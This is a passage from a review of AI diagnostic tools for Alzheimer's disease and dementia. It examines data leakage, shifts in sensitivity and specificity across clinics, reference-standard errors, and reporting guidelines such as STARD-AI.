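In ADNI, clinicians also used their judgement to make the diagnosis, but they relied on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and thinking, and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), which grades how far a person's memory and daily life have declined. Nicolae and Mocanu ranked ADNI's variables by how directly each one encodes the diagnosis.

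| Variables | Risk of leakage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MMSE, CDR and other cognitive scores | High | Clinicians used them, or close relatives, to diagnose |
| Amyloid and tau in spinal fluid | Medium | They reflect the disease process |
| PET scans | Medium | They reflect the disease process |
| Volumes of brain regions | Low | They reflect shrinkage |
| Age and the APOE4 risk gene | Low | They are risk factors |

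Nicolae and Mocanu's three-way tool was 58.7% accurate with images alone, 73.0% with brain volumes added and 87.3% with cognitive scores added. With the cognitive scores, it correctly identified 19 of 21 people with MCI, which would be an extraordinary result for an MRI tool. They attribute this result to leakage and treat it as an upper limit.

They also found that training with cognitive scores may make the image part of a tool worse. They trained the tool to match each scan with either the person's cognitive scores or their brain volumes, then tested how well the image part alone could tell MCI from normal cognition. It classified 31 of 42 scans correctly after training with volumes, but only 22 after training with cognitive scores, about the same as guessing. A model that can get the diagnosis from the scores gains little in training by also learning from the scan. The evidence is thin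 because the gap is only nine scans and each result comes from a single training run. They also tested only the high-risk cognitive scores and the low-risk volumes, so the rest of the ranking is a judgement.

How much an input gives away the answer depends on the reference standard. If amyloid PET determines the correct answers, a tool that receives an amyloid scan already has the answer, while cognitive scores are a legitimate input. Doctors also routinely have cognitive scores, so a tool may reasonably use them, but its developer should not then attribute the result to the scan alone.

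*Neuro-Duo-MIL* (Islam, Sumayya and colleagues, 2026) lists rival tools and how each team divided its data. These are the ones that choose among three or more diagnoses.

| Tool | Data | Diagnoses | Accuracy | How the developers divided the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel CNN | ADNI | 3 | 99.43% | By image |
| CNN Ensemble | OASIS | 4 | 98.35% | After making copies |
| CNN Ensemble | ADNI | 4 | 96.96% | After making copies |
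| MADDi | ADNI | 3 | 96.88% | Separation by person not reported |
| Hybrid-RViT | OASIS | 4 | 95.00% | Separation by person not reported |
| Neuro-Duo-MIL | ADNI | 3 | 94.49% | By person |
| ECAResNet269 | ADNI | 3 | 63.00% | By person |

Islam and colleagues present their 94.49% as a strong result under a strict test. They used one scan per person, which rules out leakage from repeat visits and shared slices. But eight of their twelve clinical inputs are cognitive or functional scores, including the MMSE and a version of the CDR, and they report no result from scans alone. By Nicolae and Mocanu's ranking, the tool belongs in the high-risk group. Those scores probably account for more of the 31-point gap between the last two rows than better image analysis does.

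The study also compared 14 image networks and kept the best one, apparently chosen by test accuracy, which would be another data leak. The best network's accuracy of 94.49% matches 120 correct results among the 127 people in the test. The second-best network's 86.19% does not match any whole number of people out of 127, so the two figures may not come from the same kind of test.

### The four-class Kaggle images

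The most convenient dataset is a set of 6,400 MRI slices on Kaggle, sorted by severity: 3,200 non-demented, 2,240 very mild, 896 mild and 64 moderate. It doesn't show which patient each slice came from. *Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems of Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Günaydın and Varlı, 2025) reviewed 39 studies, 13 of which used data from Kaggle. Judging by the class counts in the review's summary, 12 of those 13 used this set, with accuracies from 95.9% to 99.9%. The review lists one more study under ADNI, but that study's class counts match those of two of the Kaggle studies, so it may have used the same images.

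People who redistribute the dataset disagree about its source. Kumar and Shastri (2025), in *Alzheimer MRI Preprocessed Dataset*, credit "several websites, hospitals, and public repositories", while Li (2026), in *Augmented Alzheimer MRI 4-Classes Dataset*, credits ADNI.

The class counts suggest a third answer, that the 6,400 Kaggle images come from only 200 people. The original OASIS collection has 70 people with very mild dementia, 28 with mild and 2 with moderate. Multiplying each of those numbers by 32 gives exactly the number of Kaggle images in that class: 2,240, 896 and 64. The 3,200 non-demented images would be 32 slices from each of 100 people. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If it is right, all the images of moderate dementia come from two people.

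In that case, randomly dividing the images would put nearly all 200 people in both sets. Dividing them by person would make a test of all four stages almost pointless, because only two people have moderate dementia, and one would be in the training set and the other in the test set. Sifat and colleagues merged the three dementia stages for this reason when they used the original OASIS scans.

Adeyemi (2026), in *ADD-Net+*, tried to correct a well-known result on this dataset. The original ADD-Net paper reported 98.63% accuracy after balancing the classes with artificial images before dividing the data. Adeyemi divided the images first and added artificial ones only to the training set. Accuracy was 89.69%, with sensitivities of 94.4% for the non-demented class, 80.4% for very mild dementia, 95.5% for mild and 100% for moderate.

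Adeyemi calls the new tool "leakage-free", but this applies only to the artificial images. Adeyemi acknowledges that slices from one person may still be in both the training and test sets. The 100% sensitivity for moderate dementia is based on ten images, which may all come from two people whose other slices were in the training set.

The nine-point drop from 98.63% to 89.69% does not measure the effect of the artificial images either. When Adeyemi rebuilt the original ADD-Net and its test, accuracy was 64.01% rather than 98.63%. Dividing the data before creating the artificial images lowered that to 55.73%, but it also changed the test set. Always giving the same answer would score about 25% on the first test set, which had roughly equal classes, but up to 50% on the second, where half of the images were non-demented. Nearly all of the rise from 55.73% to 89.69% came from a better training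 method. Adeyemi reports all of this openly, but how much of the original 98.63% came from leakage remains unknown.

The highest two-way accuracy in Günaydın and Varlı's review is 100%, for separating two kinds of MCI in a local group of 89 people, with a fifth held out for testing. A perfect score on about 18 people is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 82%. The highest multi-class accuracy, 99.98%, comes from ADNI images, with 5% of them in the test set. A tool that makes one error needs at least 4,000 test images to score 99.98%, which implies at least 80,000 images in total. ADNI has far fewer volunteers, so unless the figure is an average over many runs, the test must have counted many images or copies per person.

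Günaydın and Varlı warn that near-perfect results may reflect leakage. Their summary gives the percentages of data each study used for training and testing, but rarely states whether the researchers split the data by person, so readers cannot tell from it which results to trust.

### The 88 people in the AHEPA recordings

The most widely used EEG dataset for dementia, which Khan and colleagues also used, contains 88 recordings from AHEPA, a Greek hospital. Miltiadous and colleagues sorted the 46 studies in their review into three tiers. The 12 studies in the strictest tier never used the same person's data for both training and testing, made all their choices within the training data and repeated the test with different people. Another 12 studies, in the middle tier, mostly kept people separate but tested on a single split or had other weaknesses. The other 22 had a serious flaw, such as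 dividing the data by segment instead of by person. Miltiadous and colleagues put Khan and colleagues' three-way tool in this weakest tier because it was tested on data divided by segment and scaled using everyone's recordings.

| Task | Strictest tier | Middle tier | Weakest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 82% | 89% | 97% |
| Frontotemporal or healthy | 75% | 92% | 94% |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal | 71% | 93% | 93% |
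| All three | 70% | 88% | 93% |

The pattern is consistent, and the studies with the weakest testing also report very similar results for Alzheimer's against healthy people, as expected if most of their models were recognising the same people. However, the comparison is between different models. Miltiadous and colleagues are also not neutral, because they created the dataset and their own model is in the strictest tier at 83%, though two of them rated each study independently and agreed fairly well.

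They did not always follow their own rules when rating studies. They put one study in the weakest tier for a fault that belongs in the middle tier, and another in the middle tier although they describe its data as split by segment. Two of the strict averages, for Alzheimer's against frontotemporal dementia and for all three groups, rest on only two studies each. The first average appears to use 70% for a study they list at 60%. With 60%, it would be about 66%.

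The 82% is also imprecise, because the test included only 65 people (36 with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy). A tool that gets 82% of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 89%. The strictest studies ranged from 64% to 91%, so much of the difference between them may be due to chance. Dozens of teams have also used the same 88 people, so later teams can see which methods scored well on them and start from those. This amounts to gradually choosing a model on the test set, which dividing the data by person does not prevent. Only testing on recordings from new people, ideally from another clinic, would prevent it.

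### How to spot leakage in a paper

| Route | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| One person on both sides | The test counts images or segments, and the researchers do not say that they kept each person's data together |
| Copies made before the split | The methods section describes balancing or augmentation before the split, or a rare diagnosis has more test cases than the original data could supply |
| Repeat visits | The dataset has more scans than people |
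| Choices made on the test set | There is no validation set, or the researchers pick the best of many versions by test accuracy |
| Inputs that contain the diagnosis | The inputs include MMSE, CDR or similar scores, and there is no result without them |

If a test includes 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, sensitivity can only change in steps of 2.8 percentage points, so the highest possible value below 100% is 97.2%. Mostafa and colleagues' 99.8% therefore cannot be a share of 36 people, and must come from counting segments or averaging several runs. Counting segments makes the sample look much larger than it is, though it is not leakage in itself.

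A reader can also compare the result with those from careful tests. Three-way tools that use scans without cognitive scores have mostly scored between about 60% and 75% when tested on people whose scans were not used in training, so a figure of 95% or more needs a very good explanation. Calling a test "leakage-free" is not enough, since Adeyemi uses the term, as do Nirjala and Patel, for tests that could still have slices from the same person in both the training and test sets.

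Developers can run a stronger check by repeating Yagis and colleagues' experiment. They give each person a random diagnosis, then train and test the tool exactly as before. If accuracy stays well above chance, information is leaking from the training data into the test data. The check would not detect leakage from cognitive scores among the inputs, because random diagnoses are unrelated to those scores.

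If a tool's test data don't show which patient each image came from, an outsider can say that the published accuracy is probably too high, but not by how much. A model with 98% accuracy on the Kaggle images, for example, might have learned a lot about dementia or almost nothing.

Researchers can sometimes recover which patient each image came from. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) did this for a popular set of brain-tumour images by matching them to an earlier release that listed patients. It traced 201 of the 1,600 test images, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set. Matching the 6,400 Kaggle images to the original OASIS scans could test whether they come from 200 people, and would let researchers rerun the published models with the images split by person. This would probably be harder with Li's version, which contains 12,800 images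 because it includes altered copies.

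## Do sensitivity and specificity hold in a new clinic?

Sensitivity and specificity can each change a great deal in a new clinic even when their average barely changes. In *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification*, Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained an MRI tool to separate Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition. Their network first learned general features of brain scans without diagnoses (self-supervised learning), and a small classifier then learned to diagnose from those features. They tested the tool on people held out from the training cohorts, mainly ADNI, and then, unchanged, on people from the Australian AIBL study.

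| | Own cohorts | AIBL |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 66% |
| Specificity | 82% | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82% | 80% |

The tool missed 34% of the people with dementia in AIBL, compared with 18% in its own cohorts, although Gryshchuk and colleagues cite the two-point fall in balanced accuracy as evidence of robustness. It missed about 30 of the 88 people with Alzheimer's dementia in AIBL, when the original sensitivity would have led a clinic to expect 16. Overall accuracy in AIBL was higher than balanced accuracy, at 89.9%, because 421 of the 509 people were cognitively normal.

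With 88 people, the 95% confidence interval for the new sensitivity runs from about 56% to 75%. The original 82% came from test sets with only about 40 Alzheimer's scans each. Sensitivity probably did fall, but the true drop could be well above or below 16 points.

On the three-way task, the reported sensitivity rose from 55% to 69% in AIBL. This sensitivity is a micro average, so it equals overall accuracy, and labelling everyone in AIBL normal would also have been correct for 69% of participants (421 of 612). Balanced accuracy fell from 56% to 53%.

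### How a fixed threshold produces the change

Suppose a tool's scores follow a bell curve among normal people and another among people with dementia, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for normal people and 1.83 for people with dementia, and the threshold is halfway between, at 0.915. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 82%. In a new clinic, a difference in the scans shifts everyone's score by the same amount, but the threshold stays at 0.915.

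| Change in every score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Down by 0.5 | 66% | 92% | 79% |
| Down by 1 | 47% | 97% | 72% |
| Up by 0.5 | 92% | 66% | 79% |

The AUC is 0.90 in every row, because the order of the scores never changes. Balanced accuracy falls slowly at first because the gain in one group offsets most of the loss in the other. The second row is close to the AIBL result, so a drop of about half a standard deviation in the scores would be enough to explain it. Gryshchuk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

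Sensitivity can also rise on a different dataset while specificity falls. Nirjala and Patel's tool recognised 87.3% of the Alzheimer's slices and 92.9% of the healthy ones in the Kaggle images. On the ADNI scans, which probably came from only about seven people, it recognised 97.5% of the Alzheimer's slices but only 40.4% of the healthy ones.

### Why scores shift

MRI scanners differ in magnet strength, manufacturer and settings, all of which affect how a brain looks in the image. *A4-MR* (2026) compared several general-purpose MRI models on ADNI scans from 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla machines, using one threshold for each model. Its own model had among the smallest differences between the two types of machine, at 14.9 percentage points in sensitivity and 10.5 in the false positive rate. For the other models, sensitivity differed by 15 to 22 points and the false positive rate by 19 to 26. For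 every model, sensitivity and the false positive rate moved in the same direction, as they would if the model's scores had shifted. Magnet strength may not be the only cause, because the 1.5-tesla scans come from an earlier phase of ADNI and were also processed differently.

**Severity.** *A Two‐Stage Plasma Biomarker Algorithm Reduces Amyloid PET Use* describes a model that predicts amyloid from blood tests. In 145 ADNI participants with MCI or dementia, the model had 89.4% sensitivity and 85.0% specificity. In the linked A4 and LEARN studies of people without cognitive impairment, sensitivity was 76.7% and specificity 88.6%. People without symptoms often have less amyloid, so a fixed threshold misses more of those who have it. Severity probably does not explain the AIBL result, because AIBL's patients with dementia scored slightly lower on the MMSE than ADNI's (19.5 versus about 21 out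 of 30) and were about the same age.

Brains shrink with age and with diseases other than Alzheimer's. A tool trained on people in their mid-seventies may therefore give lower scores to younger patients, because their disease is harder to tell apart from what the tool learned as normal ageing. Patients with several diseases are common in clinics but rarer in research cohorts, which often exclude them.

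Research volunteers' scans differ in quality from patients' scans. *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI and linked healthcare data* found 495 people with dementia who had a suitable type of scan in British hospital records, but only 259 of the scans passed its quality checks. Testing a tool on those 259 cannot show how it would perform on the rest. *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans* cites an ADNI-trained classifier whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.76 in a memory clinic. Moving the threshold cannot reverse this fall, because the scores of people with and without the disease overlap more.

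The mix of patients also changes overall accuracy. In *Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), a three-way MRI tool trained on AIBL had an accuracy of 69% on OASIS-3 and 32% on ADNI, although its average sensitivity was nearly the same on both (44.5% and 42.4%). Those sensitivities are not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

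A memory clinic may have no cognitively normal patients. *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model* tested a tool that uses clinical data at a Latvian dementia clinic, where all 151 patients in the test had dementia or mild cognitive impairment (MCI). The tool's diagnosis matched the neurologist's in 88.1% of cases, but diagnosing dementia in every patient would have matched in 91.4%. The tool recognised 124 of the 138 people with dementia and 9 of the 13 with MCI. Because so few patients had MCI, the confidence interval for the proportion recognised is wide, from about 42% to 87%.

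### The strongest recent tests

Few developers test their tools on outside data. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction*, cite three reviews of MRI classifiers in which 2 of 81, 0 of 16 and 6 of 114 studies did so. Lohner, Badhwar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging*, found that 5 of 75 studies had.

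Pooled figures mostly describe performance on data like those the tools were developed on. Duan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Stage-stratified benefits of AI-radiomics PET in early Alzheimer's disease*, combined nine studies of AI tools that read PET scans. They rated seven at high risk of bias for lack of external validation. One of the other two lists ADNI as its only data source, so its external validation may not have been very independent.

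The review's most striking result is for telling Alzheimer's dementia from MCI with amyloid or tau PET, with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 95%. Judging by its list of studies, both figures come from one study of 513 ADNI participants, which had no test on outside data. The main analysis also included results on training data where studies reported them, which would raise the figures further.

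Xiao, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran a better-designed test in *Weakly Supervised MRI-Based Classification of Alzheimer's Disease Using Clinical Pseudo-Labels*. They chose a model and a threshold of 0.5 using only ADNI data, then applied both unchanged to three other cohorts to distinguish Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition.

| Cohort | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI, held-out people | 88.9% | 84.1% |
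| NACC | 87.1% | 83.1% |
| Framingham Heart Study | 89.7% | 82.2% |
| AIBL | 85.5% | 89.1% |

Sensitivity and specificity both held up well, but the reported values don't match the paper's sample sizes. The paper lists 30 people with Alzheimer's dementia in AIBL, and no whole number out of 30 gives 85.5%. All five AIBL sensitivities, one for each round of training, correspond to whole numbers of people out of 62. The NACC sensitivities fit 209 people, but the paper lists 98. The tests may have been larger than stated, or the results may come from a different selection of people. Until Xiao and colleagues explain the mismatch, the table is encouraging but not firm evidence. Only the Framingham figures match the stated numbers, but they include just 29 people with Alzheimer's dementia, so the interval for sensitivity runs from about 74% to 96%.

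Lu and colleagues tested an MRI tool in a very different population. They had trained it on scans from more than 200 sites and then on ADNI, and applied it without retraining to SILCODE, a study of 722 people at a Beijing hospital. The AUC for separating Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition was 0.913. Sensitivity was 95.2% (89.8–98.2%) and specificity 85.6% (81.5–89.1%), but both are probably a little high because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.38 on the same scans. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because repeat scans of one person were counted as separate cases.

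SILCODE participants were about ten years younger than the people in the training data. In a small subset that matched the training data for age, the AUC was 0.962, which suggests that age explains part of the difference.

The two-way test left out people who felt that their memory was declining but scored normally on tests, a group common in memory clinics. Of the 350 people with follow-up who had no measurable impairment at the start, including those with memory complaints, the tool flagged 95 (27%), about twice the 14% false positive rate in the main test. Only 3 of the 95 had developed Alzheimer's dementia by the end of the study, and all 3 had reported memory complaints at the start. Lu and colleagues think many of the people flagged will develop it later, which is possible.

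*LoV3D* (2026) reports one of the best recent results on the harder three-way task. Without retraining, its tool reached 82.9% accuracy and 74.2% balanced accuracy on 621 people in AIBL. In a smaller London dataset of 69 people, its accuracy was 95.4%. It correctly classified all 346 scans from people with Alzheimer's dementia, and all 24 of its errors were false alarms, in which it labelled normal scans as MCI. Counted by scan, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 86%, a difference that the accuracy figure alone does not show.

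### Sex, age, ethnicity and education

One threshold can also work differently for groups within the same clinic. *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* describes a tool that predicts dementia from hospital patients' data. It reports these figures, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 84.9% (84.0–85.8%) | 85.1% (84.6–85.6%) |
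| Men | 88.6% (87.7–89.4%) | 74.3% (73.5–75.1%) |
| White patients | 86.7% (86.1–87.4%) | 80.3% (79.7–80.8%) |
| Asian patients | 92.8% (89.4–95.6%) | 75.5% (72.5–78.4%) |
| Patients aged 18–44 | 67.8% (57.1–81.6%) | not given here |

A man without dementia was about 1.7 times as likely as a woman without it to get a false alarm. Sensitivity was higher and specificity lower in men and Asian patients, as would happen if those groups' scores were generally higher. The paper stresses that a combined measure of sensitivity and specificity was fairly uniform across the groups, but the same kind of average hid the change in AIBL.

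The differences can be much larger in MRI tools. *A4-MR* reports that one rival model's sensitivity was 29.5 points higher for men than for women at a single threshold, while the paper's own model showed no shift by sex.

One possible cause is that the tool uses sex or race as a shortcut. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) studied whether neural networks can recognise a person's sex and race from a brain scan and what happens when the training set is unbalanced, and they found shortcuts based on both. For example, if most of the training scans with dementia come from men, a network can learn to treat features of male brains as signs of dementia.

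Education has had less attention. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) tested a model that predicts how soon people will develop dementia, using the C-index, the chance that the model correctly picks which of two people will progress first. The C-index differed by only 0.012 between people with more and less education. It was higher for the 1,005 women (0.816) than for the men (0.777), and higher for the 923 people aged 70 or under (0.830) than for the 1,034 older people (0.760). Because these figures measure how well the model ranked people within each group, they do not show whether one threshold would suit all the groups.

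*FUSION-AD* reports that sensitivity differed by at most five points across sex, age, ethnicity and education. A gap that small is hard to distinguish from chance. A study needs about 250 people with the condition in each group to reliably detect even a difference between 85% and 75% sensitivity, and Gryshchuk and colleagues' AIBL sample has 51 women and 37 men with Alzheimer's dementia. *Explainable machine learning for predicting longitudinal dementia status* compared the sexes in a test set of 15 women and 15 men. One model's recall (sensitivity) was 72.5% for women and 58.8% for men. Even if all 15 women had the condition and the tool found 11 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 48% to 89%.

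The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on ethnicity. Only 6 of the 75 studies that Lohner and colleagues reviewed reported race or ethnicity, and 79% of the participants in those six were White.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Measured sensitivity and specificity can also change because the diagnoses used to judge the tool are less reliable in one place than another. Suppose a study tests 1,000 people, half of whom have Alzheimer's disease, and its reference diagnoses are right for 80% of those with the disease and 80% of those without. The reference diagnoses would be positive for 500 people, 400 with the disease and 100 without. A perfect tool would identify the 400 and correctly classify the 100 as negative, but the study would count those 100 as missed cases. The tool's measured sensitivity would be 400 out of 500, or 80%, and by the same reasoning its specificity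 would also be 80%.

A perfect tool's measured sensitivity and specificity also depend on how common the disease is, even when the tool and the reference standard stay the same.

| Share of people with the disease | Measured sensitivity of a perfect tool | Measured specificity of a perfect tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% |

A perfect tool's measured sensitivity equals the reference standard's positive predictive value, and its measured specificity equals the reference standard's negative predictive value. Autopsy studies can therefore show the sensitivity and specificity that researchers would measure if a tool detected Alzheimer's pathology perfectly and they compared its results with clinical diagnoses.

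*Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* (Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with autopsy findings in 455 people in Munich who had died with a neurodegenerative disease. A clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's had a sensitivity of 77.3% (69.2–84.1%), close to the 80% in the example, and a specificity of 89.5% (85.6–92.6%). Its positive and negative predictive values were 75.0% and 90.6%, so a tool that always agreed with the autopsy would have had a measured sensitivity of only 75% if it were judged against the doctors' diagnoses.

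If a patient had received several diagnoses, the researchers used the correct one, which favored doctors in the comparison. But the autopsies date from 1993 to 2017, before tests for amyloid and tau were common in clinics, so diagnosis is probably better now.

Trudel, Therriault and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia*, studied 6,363 autopsies from NACC. Among people specialists had diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia, 20.2% had too little Alzheimer's pathology at autopsy to support the diagnosis. The share was 6.9% when symptoms had begun early and 23.8% when they had begun late. If judged against specialists' diagnoses, a tool that detected the pathology perfectly would therefore appear to miss far more cases in a clinic with older patients.

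Clinical diagnosis can be even less reliable outside specialist centres. *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* compared clinical and autopsy diagnoses in 287 people with dementia. A clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's had 83% sensitivity but only 47% specificity.

A tool can also look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the doctors. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* found 1,020 people in NACC's autopsy records with Lewy bodies in the outer layer of the brain. Doctors had diagnosed 47% of them with Alzheimer's but not Lewy body disease. A tool trained on such diagnoses would learn the same mistake, which would be scored as correct if the tool were also tested against them.

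Faulty labels probably explain little of the change in AIBL, where the tool only had to separate people with dementia from healthy volunteers, not identify the cause.

### What recalibration, local thresholds and harmonisation can fix

**Recalibration** for a new clinic usually means fitting a simple curve to the scores of local patients whose diagnoses are known. It can correct a large error in predicted risk, such as the one in *AdaptAD* (2026). *AdaptAD* applied its MRI tool and three alternatives to 993 people in OASIS-3, and the predicted risk of impairment was too high across the whole range, with an average gap of 24 to 27 percentage points.

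Recalibration can also correct predictions that are too cautious. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) trained a model on the first phase of ADNI and tested it on later phases, where the share of people who progressed to dementia differed by 32.8 percentage points. The calibration slope was 2.06, where 1 is ideal. If the slope were the only error, a predicted risk of 30% would have meant a true risk of about 15%, and a predicted 70% about 85%.

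But recalibration normally keeps patients in the same order, so it can't separate groups whose scores overlap. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) reports AUCs of only 0.689 to 0.719 for ADNI-trained models on OASIS-3. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 would allow at most about 64% sensitivity at 64% specificity.

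Recalibration may also leave every diagnosis unchanged. Nirjala and Patel used temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one number. This reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 13.0 to 1.5 percentage points. But the scaling does not change which diagnosis scores highest, so the tool would still have misclassified about 60% of the healthy ADNI slices.

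A clinic can correct a shift in the scores directly by setting a **local threshold**. In the bell-curve example, lowering the threshold by 0.5 would bring both sensitivity and specificity back to 82%. But a clinic needs many people with known diagnoses to choose a threshold well. If it sets the threshold so that 27 of 30 people without the condition test negative, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 78% to 98%. With 270 of 300, the range would be about 87% to 93%.

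*Characterizing the MRI signature of hippocampal sclerosis of aging* shows how badly a threshold from a small sample can fail. The aim was to distinguish Alzheimer's from hippocampal sclerosis, another cause of a shrunken hippocampus. On a second set of scans, the best thresholds from one small set still had a sensitivity of 83% to 100%, but their specificity was only 33% to 50%. Small numbers were not the only problem, because the patients in the second set were mostly older and more often had Alzheimer's as well.

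A single local threshold also does not correct for differences between men and women, or between a hospital's two scanners. Separate thresholds could, but each needs its own sample of people with known diagnoses.

Scanner harmonisation adjusts images or measurements so that those from different machines look alike. It addresses a cause of the shift between clinics and could work without local diagnoses, but it does not correct for differences in age, severity or other illness. It can also remove real signs of disease. If a hospital scans most of its memory patients on one machine and most of its healthy volunteers on another, making the two sets of scans look alike will erase some of the difference between dementia and health.

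A related approach is to train the network to ignore differences between cohorts. In *Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, one such method raised the average three-way sensitivity of an ADNI-trained tool from 49.7% to 52.9% in AIBL, from 49.4% to 56.1% in OASIS-3 and from 53.8% to 54.7% in NACC. A tool with an average sensitivity of about 55% is still wrong too often to stage patients.

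None of these methods corrects a faulty reference standard. If a hospital's doctors often mistake Lewy body disease for Alzheimer's, a threshold or probability curve fitted to their diagnoses will be fitted to those mistakes too. Testing even some of the local patients for amyloid and tau would show how often this happens.

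## What should a study report?

A clinic can estimate how a tool might perform on its own patients only if the published study describes the people tested, the threshold and the errors. Most studies leave out at least one of these or describe it vaguely.

### What studies report now

Yu and colleagues used the QUADAS-2 checklist to rate the 66 studies in their review. They put 40 studies at high risk of bias because the patients were unrepresentative or the paper described their selection poorly. For the testing of the tool itself, they rated 13 studies as high risk, 50 as unclear and 3 as low risk. In 56 studies, they could not tell how patients moved through the study or how much time passed between the tool's test and the diagnosis.

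These ratings may be a little harsh. The review's list of studies includes one on mice and one that predicts gene activity from DNA, and a checklist for diagnostic tests doesn't suit either. A study may also have been well run but poorly described. The review's own reporting has a gap too, because 115 papers should remain after the exclusions it describes, but it includes only 66.

The most detailed count of which measures researchers publish covers medical imaging as a whole. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 126 image classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis.

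| Measure | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.4% |
| AUC | 54.5% |
| F1 | 41.5% |
| Sensitivity | 35.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 19.5% |
| Specificity | 16.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 8.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 0.8% |

At least half of the papers that reported sensitivity must therefore have omitted specificity. More than half of all the papers gave no measure of uncertainty, and only 12% of the rest, less than 6% of the total, gave confidence intervals.

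Missing figures also prevent other researchers from combining results. *The Role of Machine Learning in Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson Disease* reviewed 38 studies but could pool only 12, because the rest rarely gave sensitivity, specificity or the counts needed to calculate them.

The counts for Alzheimer's tools are less complete. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) found that only about 4% of 278 studies tested a tool on an independent group of people. Günaydın and Varlı excluded papers with fewer than two performance measures, so the 39 studies they reviewed had problems despite meeting a minimum standard of reporting. No one seems to have counted how often Alzheimer's papers give a separate sensitivity and specificity for each diagnosis.

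### What STARD-AI covers

The most relevant guideline is STARD-AI, a 40-item checklist for studies that measure the accuracy of AI diagnostic tools. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as an extension of STARD 2015, which covers diagnostic tests of any kind. They consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items. The table paraphrases the eight items that matter most for sensitivity and specificity, from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. The last column follows *AUDIT-AI*, the protocol of a study that used the guideline.

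| Item | What researchers should report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The tool's intended use and its place in the clinic's workflow | Revised |
| 15c | The cutoffs or result categories, the reasons for them, and whether they were fixed in advance | 2015 |
| 19 | How they handled indeterminate results | 2015 |
| 23 | Any analysis of errors, bias and fairness | New |
| 26b | The other diagnoses among people without the condition | 2015 |
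| 28 | Whether the data match the mix of patients expected in use | New |
| 30 | The tool's results counted against the reference standard | 2015 |
| 31 | Accuracy figures with their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals | 2015 |

The intended use (item 3) lets readers judge which errors matter most, and so whether a given sensitivity or specificity is good enough.

Items 15c and 19 cover how a study chooses its threshold and how it handles indeterminate results, either of which can make a tool look better without changing it. Lu and colleagues disclosed that they had chosen their threshold on the test scans, so readers know to treat the results with some caution. The handling of indeterminate results can matter even more, as it did for the Lumipulse blood test.

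Items 26b and 28 concern the study participants. If a paper describes its comparison group only as "controls", readers cannot tell whether the reported specificity would hold among patients with MCI or another dementia.

Item 30, the cross-tabulation, is probably the most useful, because readers can calculate most of the other figures from its counts. Tanzi and colleagues do not list specificity among their measures, but they print the full confusion matrix for each model, so readers can calculate specificity themselves.

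Item 23 covers analyses of errors and fairness only "if undertaken", so researchers who did none have nothing to report under it.

Five of these eight items date from 2015, so a lack of guidance does not explain why so few of the 2023 imaging papers gave confidence intervals. However, many of those papers probably came from engineers whom no editor had asked to follow STARD.

### Where STARD-AI is silent

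STARD-AI's items are written for a single target condition that each person either has or does not have. No item mentions tools that choose among three or more diagnoses. A paper on a three-way tool could arguably satisfy item 31 by reporting one averaged sensitivity with a narrow confidence interval, without naming the averaging method or showing that the tool misses most people with MCI. A full three-by-three matrix would satisfy item 30, but perhaps so would a two-by-two table that merges MCI with one of the other two categories.

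The guideline also has no item that directly covers whether researchers kept each person's data on one side of the split between training and test data. Item 15b covers how they trained and tested the tool, with sample sizes. A study that split EEG recordings by segment, so that one person's data could fall on both sides, could still report all of that accurately. Item 15b may be meant to cover the split, but an explicit item would be safer, given how much this mistake can inflate the results.

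### Reporting guidelines and bias tools

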